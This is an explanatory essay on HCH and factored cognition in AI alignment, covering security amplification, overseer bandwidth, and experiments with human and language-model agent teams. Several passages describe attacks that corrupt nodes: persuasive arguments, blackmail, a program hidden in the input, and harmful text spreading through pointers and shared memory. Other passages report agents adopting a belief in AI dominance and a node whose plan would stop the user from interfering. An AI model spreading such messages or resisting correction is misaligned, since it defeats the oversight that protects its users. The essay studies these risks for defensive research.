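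The manual works better if every message goes to a worker who has just read the manual and sees only a written page, because the team tested Bob under those conditions. The tests become less useful for predicting Bob's behavior as he handles more messages. After a hundred, he has read a great deal besides the manual and may have developed habits that the team never saw.

The hired worker's memory helps prevent misunderstandings but can make his messages harder to check. One commenter feared that HCH would resemble a game of Chinese whispers, with small differences in how people understand words adding up from level to level. A Bob who remembers the conversation can say what he meant and notice when a later request contradicts an earlier one. But the case for this picture relied on other people being able to monitor short messages in plain language. "Yes, there was only one" is short and plain,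 yet a monitor who hasn't seen the earlier messages may not be able to tell what it means.

Wei Dai challenged the idea that the table and the manual are simply stronger than the hired worker. Some people liked Christiano's approach because the system would learn to reason in ways that humans endorse, and so might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. They contrasted it with "highly reliable agent design", a research programme that aimed to work out formally how an AI should reason before anyone built one. If Alice's team has to write the table, or a manual that Bob merely unpacks, researchers again have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance.

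Saunders partly agreed. The table needs a way to resolve every mistake, which might take a great deal of work. Bob can understand a question with a typo that would make the table fail, though he can notice less if he may see only very short inputs. Saunders still saw a difference from formal design, which aims for something compact. A table can be enormous, and its writers can make it more robust by adding more human reasoning, such as entries for every harmless misspelling or a thousand questions that test whether something has gone wrong. He thought the task could be easier than formal design but "still tricky to get right".

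Another commenter thought that the table and the manual sounded like old-fashioned AI built from handwritten rules, and that in that case HCH explained little about what to aim for. Saunders accepted that HCH needs a larger account of why the whole computation would be safe. He thought HCH might still make a safe system of that kind easier to specify, but found this hard to argue rigorously without a specification to point to.

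Nodes that keep state could do some of the researchers' work. A tree that can ask follow-up questions and build on earlier conversations might discover that trains can run through a town before it has a station, so Alice's team would not have to think of that beforehand. But the team would not have checked whatever else the tree worked out.

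## How a harmful message could spread

The node that misdated Marley's station was trying to help. A node might also read a message that makes it stop trying to help, and then pass that message on to other nodes.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. His example is a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group's work. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders adds blackmail and inputs that exploit quirks in how people think. Both worry more that a compromised node may try to corrupt the others than about losing the node itself.

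A chain letter spreads in a similar way. Some readers copy it out and send it on to avoid the bad luck threatened in it, but most throw it away, so it soon dies out. In HCH, however, every node is a copy of the same person, so a message that works on one node will probably work on any other that reads it in similar circumstances.

### Up, down and sideways

In weak HCH, a node has to read everything it passes on. If the attack is in the original question, the top node reads it first, so the routes through the tree hardly matter. The routes become important when a harmful message starts lower in the tree, for example when a bottom-level node convinces itself of a bad argument.

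That node can put the argument in its reply. If the argument convinces its parent, the parent can pass it up in its own reply and down in any subquestions it has not yet asked. In the ten-level tree that Christiano and cousin_it discussed, nine replies would take the argument from the bottom to the top. If every node asks its ten questions one at a time, the argument can reach everyone who has not started work, which is on average about half the tree, or more than 500 million people. If every node instead asks all ten questions before reading any answers, the argument can only go up, and it reaches ten people, including the one at the top who writes the final answer.

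Data pointers let a message spread from one branch of the tree to another. A corrupted node could add a harmful text to the tree's growing collection of lemmas, and a node higher up could then pass the collection to later branches. Nodes that forward the collection without reading it aren't harmed, but they can't detect the problem either. Any node that opens the pointer to the text sees the message word for word. This can happen much later, because the tree never deletes a stored text.

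With agent pointers, harmful messages can come from a node that others consult repeatedly. If a parent tells fifty children "For questions about the car, ask @3" and @3 is corrupted, all fifty have a bad adviser. @3 can try a different argument in every exchange, while a corrupted child in weak HCH has only one reply in which to persuade its parent.

Immutability offers some protection. If a corrupted child writes to a healthy @3, only the new version of @3 remembers the message, and anyone else with the old pointer still reaches the healthy version. A shared memory that any node can overwrite would lack this protection.

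| Messages can contain | New route for a harmful message | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Up in replies and down in later subquestions | Every node on the way has to read it and write it out |
| Data pointers | Sideways, or much later, in stored texts that nodes forward unread | It affects only nodes that open the label |
| Agent pointers | From a reused node to everyone who consults it | Earlier versions of the node stay as they were |
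| Text and labels, with a shared memory that nodes can overwrite | To any node that reads the changed entry | Nothing in the structure of the tree |

### More copies, more chances

Saunders points out that a larger tree is more likely to contain a corrupted node, even if nobody is attacking it. Suppose each call to a human has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted. The chance that a million calls all go well is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one corruption is about 63%. The tree that sorted a million numbers had about 22 million nodes, so it would contain about 22 corrupted ones on average.

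Christiano uses the same rate when he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an urge to "watch the world burn". The ten-level tree has 1.1 billion working days, so about 1,100 of them would be bad. He hopes that combining copies could reduce the rate to one day in a billion, but even then the tree would have a 67% chance of at least one bad day.

One way to combine copies is to give each question to three of them and take the majority answer. The majority is bad only if two copies fail on the same question, which happens about three times in a trillion. The chance of a bad majority anywhere in the ten-level tree then falls to about 0.3%, but the work takes three times the labour.

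Voting works only if the failures are independent. Christiano notes that if ten copies of him see the same persuasive argument, all ten become saboteurs. He therefore treats chance failures and attacks as separate problems. He thinks the problem of chance failures is probably solvable, because a large group of mostly reliable people is very unlikely to have more than one bad member at a time. For attacks, he wants to build a group that is harder to corrupt than any of its members, which he calls security amplification.

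### Spread between language-model agents

Nobody can run HCH to measure any of this. The closest available substitute is a group of language-model agents that pass text to each other and may all be copies of one model.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project. One agent started with a belief and the aim of spreading it. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the idea that AI systems should dominate humans. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones. Three of the six models tested adopted the belief in AI dominance, and the more capable models tended to resist it better. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. When the first agent could reach the others only through one intermediary, the belief usually failed to get past that agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but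 currently limited.

These results are encouraging for weak HCH, where most messages would need to pass through several intermediaries and somebody could warn the human in advance. But the results are about beliefs that a simple search found, and a more determined attacker might find better ones.

The shape of the network also affects how errors spread. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) took 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and measured how often the group's final answer became wrong. This happened up to 19% less often when the agents formed a chain than when they were all connected to each other. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims spread least in a ring, where agents had contact only with their neighbours,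 and most in networks where a few hubs had many connections.

A tree has few connections, like a chain, but every parent is a hub for its children. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared errors that began with a managing agent to errors that began with a worker. A worker's error spread only if the manager adopted it, but in one of the two frameworks tested, a manager's error made the whole system fail every time. This suggests that corruption near the top of an HCH tree would be much worse than near the bottom. Chance failures would mostly start at the bottom, where nine-tenths of the ten-level tree's nodes are.

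The closest match to spread through stored text is *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulated assistants that had private memories and never wrote to each other. A harmful instruction still spread through the ordinary documents their users exchanged. In the larger simulations, it reached 60–80% of the assistants and passed through as many as eight in a row. However, the attacker had outside help that restored the instruction's original wording along the way. When the assistants had to pass it on from memory, they summarized it or left parts out, and it got weaker with each step.

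Weak HCH would have some of the same protection, because nodes often put what they have read into their own words. Data pointers remove this protection, because a stored text stays unchanged no matter how many nodes forward its label.

Undoing the damage afterwards can be hard. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a group of agents that still failed after the defenders had found and repaired the original attackers, and argues that defences must also deal with the agents the attackers have infected. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, says recovery becomes much harder when agents are connected and share memory. An immutable tree has an advantage because it can return to the version of each node from before the corruption, but somebody still has to work out when the corruption began, and the harmful text remains in storage.

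### Handling a text without reading it

Pointers create new routes for a harmful message, but they also let a tree handle dangerous material with less exposure. Suppose the museum wants to know which of two letters is older, and one of them contains an attack. In weak HCH, the top node has to read both letters. With data pointers, it can ask one child for the date on letter #1 and another for the date on letter #2. It receives the dates as pointers #3 and #4, then asks whether #3 is earlier than #4. The only answer it reads is "Yes", which is too short to contain a persuasive argument.

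The tree could find the date without any one node reading the whole letter. Different nodes could each open a few words and report whether they look like part of a date. Christiano hopes security amplification can work by having the tree divide anything dangerous into pieces too small to be dangerous.

Christiano states this in terms of the complexity of a query, meaning anything someone might ask the agent. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person. Suppose the tree can keep splitting any query until the pieces have complexity k⁰. If k⁰ is less than kᴬ, no piece can be an attack, even if the original query was. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one person. He hoped to repeat this, building groups out of groups, until any remaining attack would be too complex for anyone to find.

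The plan needs a measure of complexity. Christiano tentatively measures a query's complexity by how likely a person would be to come up with it if asked to pick a query at random. If the probability is µ, the complexity is −log µ, so with logarithms to base 2, a query that is half as likely is one bit more complex. Half of the time, the person picks a query and then chooses one of the subqueries that would arise in answering it. A subquery is therefore simple if it could have come from many different queries. For example, "When did #1 happen?" might arise in asking whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether an event resulted from the Spanish flu.

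Suppose every query leads to 16 subqueries. Each subquery then gets at least 1/32 of the probability of any query that leads to it, because the person chooses subqueries only half of the time. If 32 equally likely queries lead to the same subquery, that subquery is at least as likely as each of them. If 64 do, it is at least twice as likely, and so at least one bit simpler. Splitting is therefore sure to reduce complexity only if the original query is hard to guess from the subquery. Using labels in place of names helps, because the original query is much easier to guess from "When did the Spanish flu happen?" than from "When did #1 happen?"

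Christiano did not think this was the right definition and expected someone to find a better one. The argument also works only if the tree can split every complex query into simpler pieces, which is again the question of factored cognition.

### The low-bandwidth overseer

Saunders noticed that people who discussed Christiano's plans pictured the human overseer in two different ways. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and reads as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to see only inputs from a small, fixed set, and this limit covers the answers to subquestions as well as the original question. Anything outside the set stays hidden, and the overseer sees only a label for it.

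The set has to be small so that people can test it for attacks. Christiano estimated that a person inventing a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people choosing queries at random. Ten people searching for a year would then find as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random queries would.

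On this basis, Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries not to contain an attack. He felt "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and did not know where in between the attacks would begin. He was thinking of a careful AI researcher who had been briefed on every problem others could think of. The figures are his intuitions, since nobody had carried out the search.

Saunders worked out how much a person could see at each end of this range.

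| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The figures for English assume that each word is one of about six likely choices given the words before it. An attacker does not have to write typical English, so the system would need to reject unusual sentences. If it accepted any combination of words, the second row would apply, and two words would use up the safer limit.

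"Could letter #1 be genuine, according to town history #2?" has ten words, so it is just about small enough. The same task took about 100 words in the text-only tree, and at six choices per word there are nearly 10⁷⁸ texts of that length. Answers also count toward the limit of 10⁸ possible pages. If a node's question is one of a million possible questions, the node can read only six yes-or-no answers without exceeding that limit.

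The low-bandwidth overseer needs data pointers, because under this limit weak HCH could answer at most 10⁸ different questions. Follow-up messages weaken the limit, because the number of possible conversations multiplies with each message, as it did for Saunders's lookup table. With 10⁸ possible messages, there are 10³² possible conversations by the fourth message, which is past the point where Christiano felt pretty unsafe. To stay within the limit, the node would have to keep its memory behind a pointer and look at only a little of it at a time.

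Saunders thought the high-bandwidth version would become insecure as the tree grew. But it would be easier to build and would benefit from the common sense of people who see whole problems. For the low-bandwidth version, researchers would first have to work out how to divide tasks safely into tiny pieces. Saunders became more nervous about whether Christiano's plan would succeed when he realized that it relied on this version. He still thought high-bandwidth trees were worth studying, partly because they might be safe enough for limited tasks over a limited time. Christiano thought other techniques might make the final trained model secure even if its overseer was not.

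### What fragments leave out

Wei Dai suggested translation as an example of a skill that is lost when a task is split up. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence but cannot fully explain how, so they can't write instructions that would let a group of people translate equally well when each sees only a word or two.

Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks even though the translations would get worse. After enough splitting, the tree might contain no knowledge of French and be able to output only a suggestion to consult a dictionary.

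In a later discussion, Wei Dai asked Christiano how a tree would find the meaning of a sentence about some unruly pupils who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time." Christiano said it would try every way of cutting the sentence in two, such as just before "couldn't". It would ask for the likely meanings of each half, then how plausible each combination was. Wei Dai had chosen the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. A fluent reader can find the second meaning without searching for it, but Christiano thought the tree might find it only by searching a very large database of how people use such phrases, or by deliberately looking for meanings close to the first.

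Other skills that seem to need the whole picture may suffer less when a task is split into parts. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two people argue about whether an image shows a cat. One claims that it has pointy ears, then supports this with a simpler claim about the angle between two lines, and so on until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that a tree could recognize images by working through the same claims in reverse. Saunders noted that this is very different from how a person sees a cat.

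For translation, Christiano answered that the tree doesn't need every skill itself, because it can learn to use outside information, including human experts. A node could send the French sentence to a translator without reading it and receive the English version behind a label. But the translator has to read the whole sentence, so an attack in it might work on them, and a corrupted translator could send back something harmful. The tree would have to weigh that risk against the value of a good translation. Christiano admitted that this does not remove the problem, but thought it might separate the problem from training the AI.

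Wei Dai replied that the tree would face the same choice with the expert. If it gives the expert large pieces of text, it may corrupt the expert and then learn from the corrupted answers. If it gives the expert small pieces, the expert can't use their full skill. Wei Dai also worried about competition, since an AI that reads whole sentences would translate better than one that doesn't. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular methods of training AI, and that learning from a harmful source would be dangerous whichever method people used.

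Wei Dai's most serious concern was that helpfulness might resemble translation. People who try to help someone rely on a sense of what that person wants, and this sense may work only when they see the whole situation. Nodes that see a few words at a time might take requests too literally without realizing it. Christiano regarded this as a failure of competence. He thought an AI could misjudge what a user wants and still be safe, provided it treated its judgment as provisional and let the user correct it. This requires nodes that see only fragments to recognize when to ask the user, and Wei Dai doubted that they could.

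### A program hidden in the input

Even if no message could corrupt any individual node, someone might still take control of the tree. Eric Langlois made this objection in 2018 to Christiano's meta-execution, in which nodes see only small parts of the input. Christiano awarded the objection $3,000 in a contest for criticisms of his approach.

Suppose one of the museum's letters contains a list of rules and a long row of symbols. One node asks how the first rule applies to the first symbol, and another node applies it. They continue until they have run a program that the letter's author wrote, and its output becomes the tree's final answer. Every node is still trying to help, and none has read a persuasive argument. Each page looks like the clerical work in Hubinger's proof that strong HCH can run any program.

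Langlois acknowledged that a particular tree doesn't have to be universal just because the scheme allows it. But he thought any tree good enough to answer general questions probably would be, because computer systems become universal very easily. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists software that can run any program even though its designers never intended this, and warns that attackers can use this ability against the rest of the system. Langlois compared the danger to a known kind of attack on ordinary software, in which the intruder adds no code but makes existing pieces of the program run in a harmful order.

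The objection does not show that a tree would run whatever program it was given. A cook who can follow any recipe can still proofread a cookbook without cooking anything. The tree is in danger only if its nodes can be led to treat material they are studying as instructions. Labels make this mistake easy, because a node asked "What do we get if we apply #1 to #2?" cannot tell whether the rules behind #1 came from the museum or from the letter.

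Saunders added that if a useful tree has to be universal, its designers may have to hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. Restricting what each node sees would make the node safer but the tree as a whole easier to exploit, because the tree would be less able to notice a harmful input and avoid it. By contrast, a person who read the whole letter might wonder why it was full of rules and symbols.

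Christiano described the objection as a reason to think security amplification is harder than it seems. He later added a note to a 2016 essay on the subject, saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

He had already recognized that a group can misbehave even when all its members are sound. For example, the group may favour certain ideas or habits as they pass from node to node, until some of these start to pursue goals of their own. He thought repeated security amplification would probably deal with this, since it applies to groups as well as individuals, but said researchers lacked the tools to analyse it.

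His other example involves no attacker. A node asks "What does the user want?" and receives a label that stands for a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" In asking this, the node treats an uncertain description as if it were complete, though both questions sound harmless. The best plan according to that description might include preventing the user from interfering. When Wei Dai asked what the node should do instead, Christiano suggested asking what to do given that the description is only a best guess, which would allow for checking with the user. He concluded that the human in the tree needs to know which kinds of question are dangerous, because good sense alone would not be enough.

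## What experiments with people and language models show

No experiment runs HCH, but people and language models have worked in small trees under different rules about what workers can pass to each other. In some trees a worker can only report back, while in others workers can share references to stored material, keep their state between messages or write to each other directly. Such experiments can show whether these additions help on a particular task, how much extra work they require and where mistakes arise. The best comparisons give the same workers the same task under different rules and hold the total amount of work fixed, but few experiments do this. Without a fixed total, a team that does ten times as much work as one worker may do better for that reason alone.

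### Ought's experiments with people

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with its Mosaic app. Each had seven to ten participants, from OpenAI and similar organizations. In all but one session they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and in most sessions they had 90 seconds per page. Mosaic had data pointers. In early trials Ought told participants not to open too many, but it later let them do anything the app allowed.

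A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the tree at least an hour or two, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It also thought the 90-second limit made people frantic and the problem harder than necessary, and it became more hopeful about limiting how much a person could read and write per page, for example to 400 characters. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." Ought reported no sessions without pointers, so the results don't show how much the pointers helped.

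The Relay experiments, in which programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles, had no tree. Everyone edited the same document and code, which makes Relay the closest human test of a shared memory that anyone can overwrite. The players made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. This result is better than it sounds, because many problems received no more work than a single person might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the 281 turns come to about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per problem.

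The long chains are more informative. In one, 41 players spent almost seven hours on a single problem. A mistake in one line of code survived to the end because it was hard for anyone to understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant remembered spending the whole turn reading ten-page documents. The same person made the most progress when the notes included a small task that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Shared notes therefore helped when an earlier player had split up the problem, and otherwise mostly gave the next player more to read.

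In 2019, Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers, partly because trees for interesting tasks became extremely large. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which two experts have read a music review and a judge decides which of them is giving an honest answer about it. The other expert is trying to deceive the judge, who can read at most 650 characters. The judge can ask up to six questions, and for each one a different judge decides between the experts' answers in the same way. The experts can lie about everything except quotations from the review. These trees also grew large, and one ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, without reaching a verdict. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

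Ought (2020) then tested a simpler version, in which experts built the whole tree in advance. One expert made a true or false claim about a film review and supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the system accepted the claim only if every step met a threshold. With subclaims, the system classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, compared with 65% when judges saw only the claim and quotations, and 55% when they saw the claim alone. Ten of the 11 claims it accepted were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and other thresholds gave accuracies as low as 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

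With one of those other pass marks, nine false claims got through. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, the same difficulty that page 213 of the town history posed for the museum's tree. For example, one false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review made this clear, but no single short quotation did. A judge with a label for the full review could have looked for those remarks. Ought did not try that, and none of its experiments compared groups doing the same task with and without an addition.

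### Subagents that only report back

Such comparisons cost much less to run with language models than with people. In an early test, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, arithmetic problems with nested expressions. With one level of nesting, the model was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, those figures were 17% and under 2%. Splitting the problem helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly with more nesting because every step had to be right.

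Today's AI agents often delegate work in a way that resembles weak HCH. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the main agent can hand a task to a subagent, which normally sees none of the main agent's conversation except what the main agent puts in its prompt. Anthropic therefore advises including any decisions or error messages the subagent needs. It also notes that the subagent might read dozens of files but returns only its final message. The main purpose of this arrangement is to keep the main agent's limited context window from filling up with material it will not need again.

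This only partly resembles weak HCH, because the prompt can contain file paths. The subagent can open those files or pass the paths on, so a file path works like a data pointer, except that the file can change. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* also describes "forked" subagents, which start with a copy of the whole conversation so far. Forking a subagent is therefore like sending a new message to a saved version of a node.

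Anthropic's research system is the best-known example of this kind of delegation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents, which look for information in parallel. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, a team of agents using Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better on research tasks than Opus 4 alone.

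The comparison did not hold computation equal. The team used about 15 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from reading more. This could still favour delegation, since a single agent has only one context window to read with, but the result does not show that dividing the question produced better thinking about it.

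### Long inputs behind a handle

The clearest evidence about data pointers comes from *Recursive Language Models*, which tested a system that gives a model a pointer to a long prompt instead of the text itself. In the main tests, GPT-5 was the top node and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answered the subcalls. One of the comparison systems could also write code and make subcalls, but it loaded the whole prompt into the top model's context.

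The table gives scores out of 100. In the first task, the model needs facts from several of 1,000 documents. In the second, it answers questions about a large body of code. In the third, it must classify nearly every line of a dataset, and in the fourth, it must compare nearly every pair of entries.

| Task and input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Prompt in context, with code and subcalls | Handle and code, no subcalls | Handle, one level of subcalls | Handle, up to three levels |
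|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, 6–11 million | 0 | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 |
| Code, 23,000–4.2 million | 24 | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Lines, 131,000 | 44 | 40 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| Pairs, 32,000 | 0.1 | 28 | 44 | 58 | 76 |

Comparing the second and fourth columns of scores comes closest to testing pointers alone, since both systems could delegate. The system with the handle scored higher on every task. On the documents it had to, because the prompt did not fit into the other system's context. But the inputs for the last two tasks did fit, and the handle still raised the scores from 40 to 56 and from 28 to 58. The tests did not hold spending equal, but the system with the handle spent less on both of these tasks (43 cents per question against 85 on the lines, and 33 cents against $1.11 on the pairs), so higher spending can't explain its higher scores.

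The handle accounts for most of the system's performance when the answer depends on a few passages. On the documents, the system scored 88 without any subcalls, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94 when the researchers put the documents in a file for it. OpenCode scored under 5 on the pairs, even with a file. When nearly every line matters, searching for keywords is a poor substitute for reading them all. On those tasks, subcalls added 14 to 20 points to the score with the handle alone.

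Deeper trees helped only if the nodes were good enough. With GPT-5, the score on the pairs rose from 58 to 76 as the allowed depth increased from one to three. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and its score on the code questions fell from 66 with no subcalls to 44 with three levels, because each level gave a faulty program another chance to spoil the result. On the documents, however, greater depth raised its score from 46 to 69.

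Good instructions for splitting up problems also mattered. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39% alone and 51% with the recursive system. The score rose from 37% to 93% in chess but fell from 26% to 6% in mathematics. When the researchers added hints about how to split up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32% and the overall score to 66%. The hints resemble Saunders's Overseer's Manual, but the experiment tested only whether they improved the answers, not whether they made the system safer.

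The cost of a single run was hard to predict. The median recursive run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but the average was higher because a few runs ran into difficulty and kept making calls. The tree's budget matters little in ideal HCH, but in practice it limits how much such runs can cost.

### Agents that write to each other

Claude Code can also run a team of agents that exchange messages. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent and several teammates, each with its own context, a mailbox and usually access to a shared task list. A teammate stays available after finishing its work, so others can ask it follow-up questions. This resembles an agent pointer, but each message changes the teammate, whereas Ought's scheme keeps the earlier version available.

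The shared list and files create the problems that made Christiano and Ought wary of overwriting. A lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task, but nothing similar protects the project's files, so Anthropic advises giving each teammate different files to edit. For agents working separately, Anthropic recommends a separate copy of the project for each agent. This is closer to an immutable tree because someone has to decide later how to combine the copies.

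Anthropic still calls the teams experimental and leaves them off by default. It recommends them for research, for reviewing work, and for testing several explanations of a bug at once, where teammates can challenge each other's findings. It suggests a single agent or subagents for work that has to proceed step by step or that involves many changes to one file. It also warns that teams use significantly more tokens. Anthropic offers this advice about its own product without measurements, but an experiment at Google and MIT supports much of it.

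### The same tasks with different rules

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, workers do not communicate, and the system simply joins their answers together.
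- In a centralized team, workers write only to a manager, over several rounds.
- In a decentralized team, every worker can write to every other, and they try to agree.
- A hybrid team has a manager and also lets workers write to each other.

The centralized team is closest to a tree, although the manager can return to the same workers, which weak HCH does not allow. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved. Some of the independent team's figures come from rounded percentage changes, so they are approximate.

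| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Communication helped in financial analysis, where one worker could study the news about a company, another its official filings and a third its operations, and the manager then combined their findings. But most of the gain came from dividing the work. A team whose workers didn't communicate with each other beat a single agent by 20 points, and communication added another six to eight.

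In Minecraft, every team did much worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one worker to find the recipe, which takes no time, and another to check the inventory, which everybody could already see, so only the third worker did anything necessary. Communication reduced the gap, since the teams that talked did better than the one that did not, but the main mistake was dividing the task at all.

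Letting workers write to each other, instead of sending everything through a manager, made surprisingly little difference. The decentralized and centralized teams were within five points of each other on every row of the table, with the decentralized team ahead on three kinds of task and the centralized team ahead on two. On a sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands into a computer, the centralized team solved 28%, the independent team 35% and a single agent 34%. The hybrid team, which had both a manager and direct messages, had a slightly lower average success rate than the centralized team. It took 44 turns per task on average, compared with 28 for the centralized team and 7 for a single agent.

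Some of these differences are too small to trust. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so each combination's score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points, although the averages over eight models are more stable. Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted the best arrangement in 87% of cases not used to fit it, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. One of their rules of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The decentralized team's small gain in office work is an exception, and the statistical evidence for the rule is weaker when the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks.

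It is also unclear whether the teams and the single agents had equal resources. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt, but they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. The single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the centralized team, with almost the same overall success rate, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the limit covered reasoning but not messages. If the teams did use more tokens, that may explain part of their gain in financial analysis, and it makes their losses in Minecraft look even worse.

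Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, so a fixed budget leaves little reasoning for each agent in teams of more than three or four. In separate tests with up to nine agents, the best team size depended on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents wrote to each other. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at a size of about eight. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of the work. This finding does not show that teams of eight built the best applications, because it measures only token use.

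### How mistakes travelled

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized teams and 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures come from an analysis of the tokens in each run and estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers a team gives. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. After allowing for other differences between the teams, Kim and colleagues found no significant overall link between the amplification figure and success.

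The breakdown of mistakes shows more clearly what a manager can do. A single agent forgot or left out something already established at a rate of 16–25%, depending on the setting. The rate was 24% for independent teams, 11% when workers wrote to each other and 8% when a manager collected their results. The low rate with a manager is surprising, since dividing up work normally loses context, but the manager compared several reports and could notice a gap in one of them. Contradictions also became less common. However, teams made a new kind of mistake, such as misunderstanding a message or doing conflicting work, at a rate of 2% with a manager, 3% with direct messages and 12% in the hybrid team, where the rules for communicating were most complicated.

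Communication can also turn good answers into bad ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, on tasks from medicine to programming. Many of the failures began after the agents first saw each other's answers. The agents agreed too early, ignored a minority that was right, or kept a mistaken view of the problem from round to round. A vote among copies needs the copies to fail independently, and agents no longer do so once they have read each other's answers. However, Pitre and colleagues looked only at failures, so their data can't show how often the same exchanges corrected a mistake.

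Other failures begin before any worker has sent an answer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. About 42% of the failures came from the system's design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from breakdowns between agents, such as missing context or conflicting assumptions, and the rest from poor checking or stopping too soon. The gains over a single agent were often minimal, and rewording the instructions was not enough to fix the failures. Follow-up questions might prevent some of the breakdowns between agents, but they would help less with a badly designed division of labour.

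According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues' dataset contains over 1,600 annotated records of runs. They compared the systems to organizations, which can fail badly when their structure is wrong, even if their members are very capable. Ought worried about the same problem in large trees.

### How far these systems are from HCH

The workers in the recent experiments are trained models, whereas HCH starts from a human whom somebody has reason to trust. A model can also read much more at once. GPT-5's context holds 272,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words, while one of Ought's workers can read fewer than 4,000 words in fifteen minutes, so pointers would become useful to people on much shorter texts. But a model can have trouble with a text much shorter than its context, as GPT-5 did with the pairs, which took up only about an eighth of the space.

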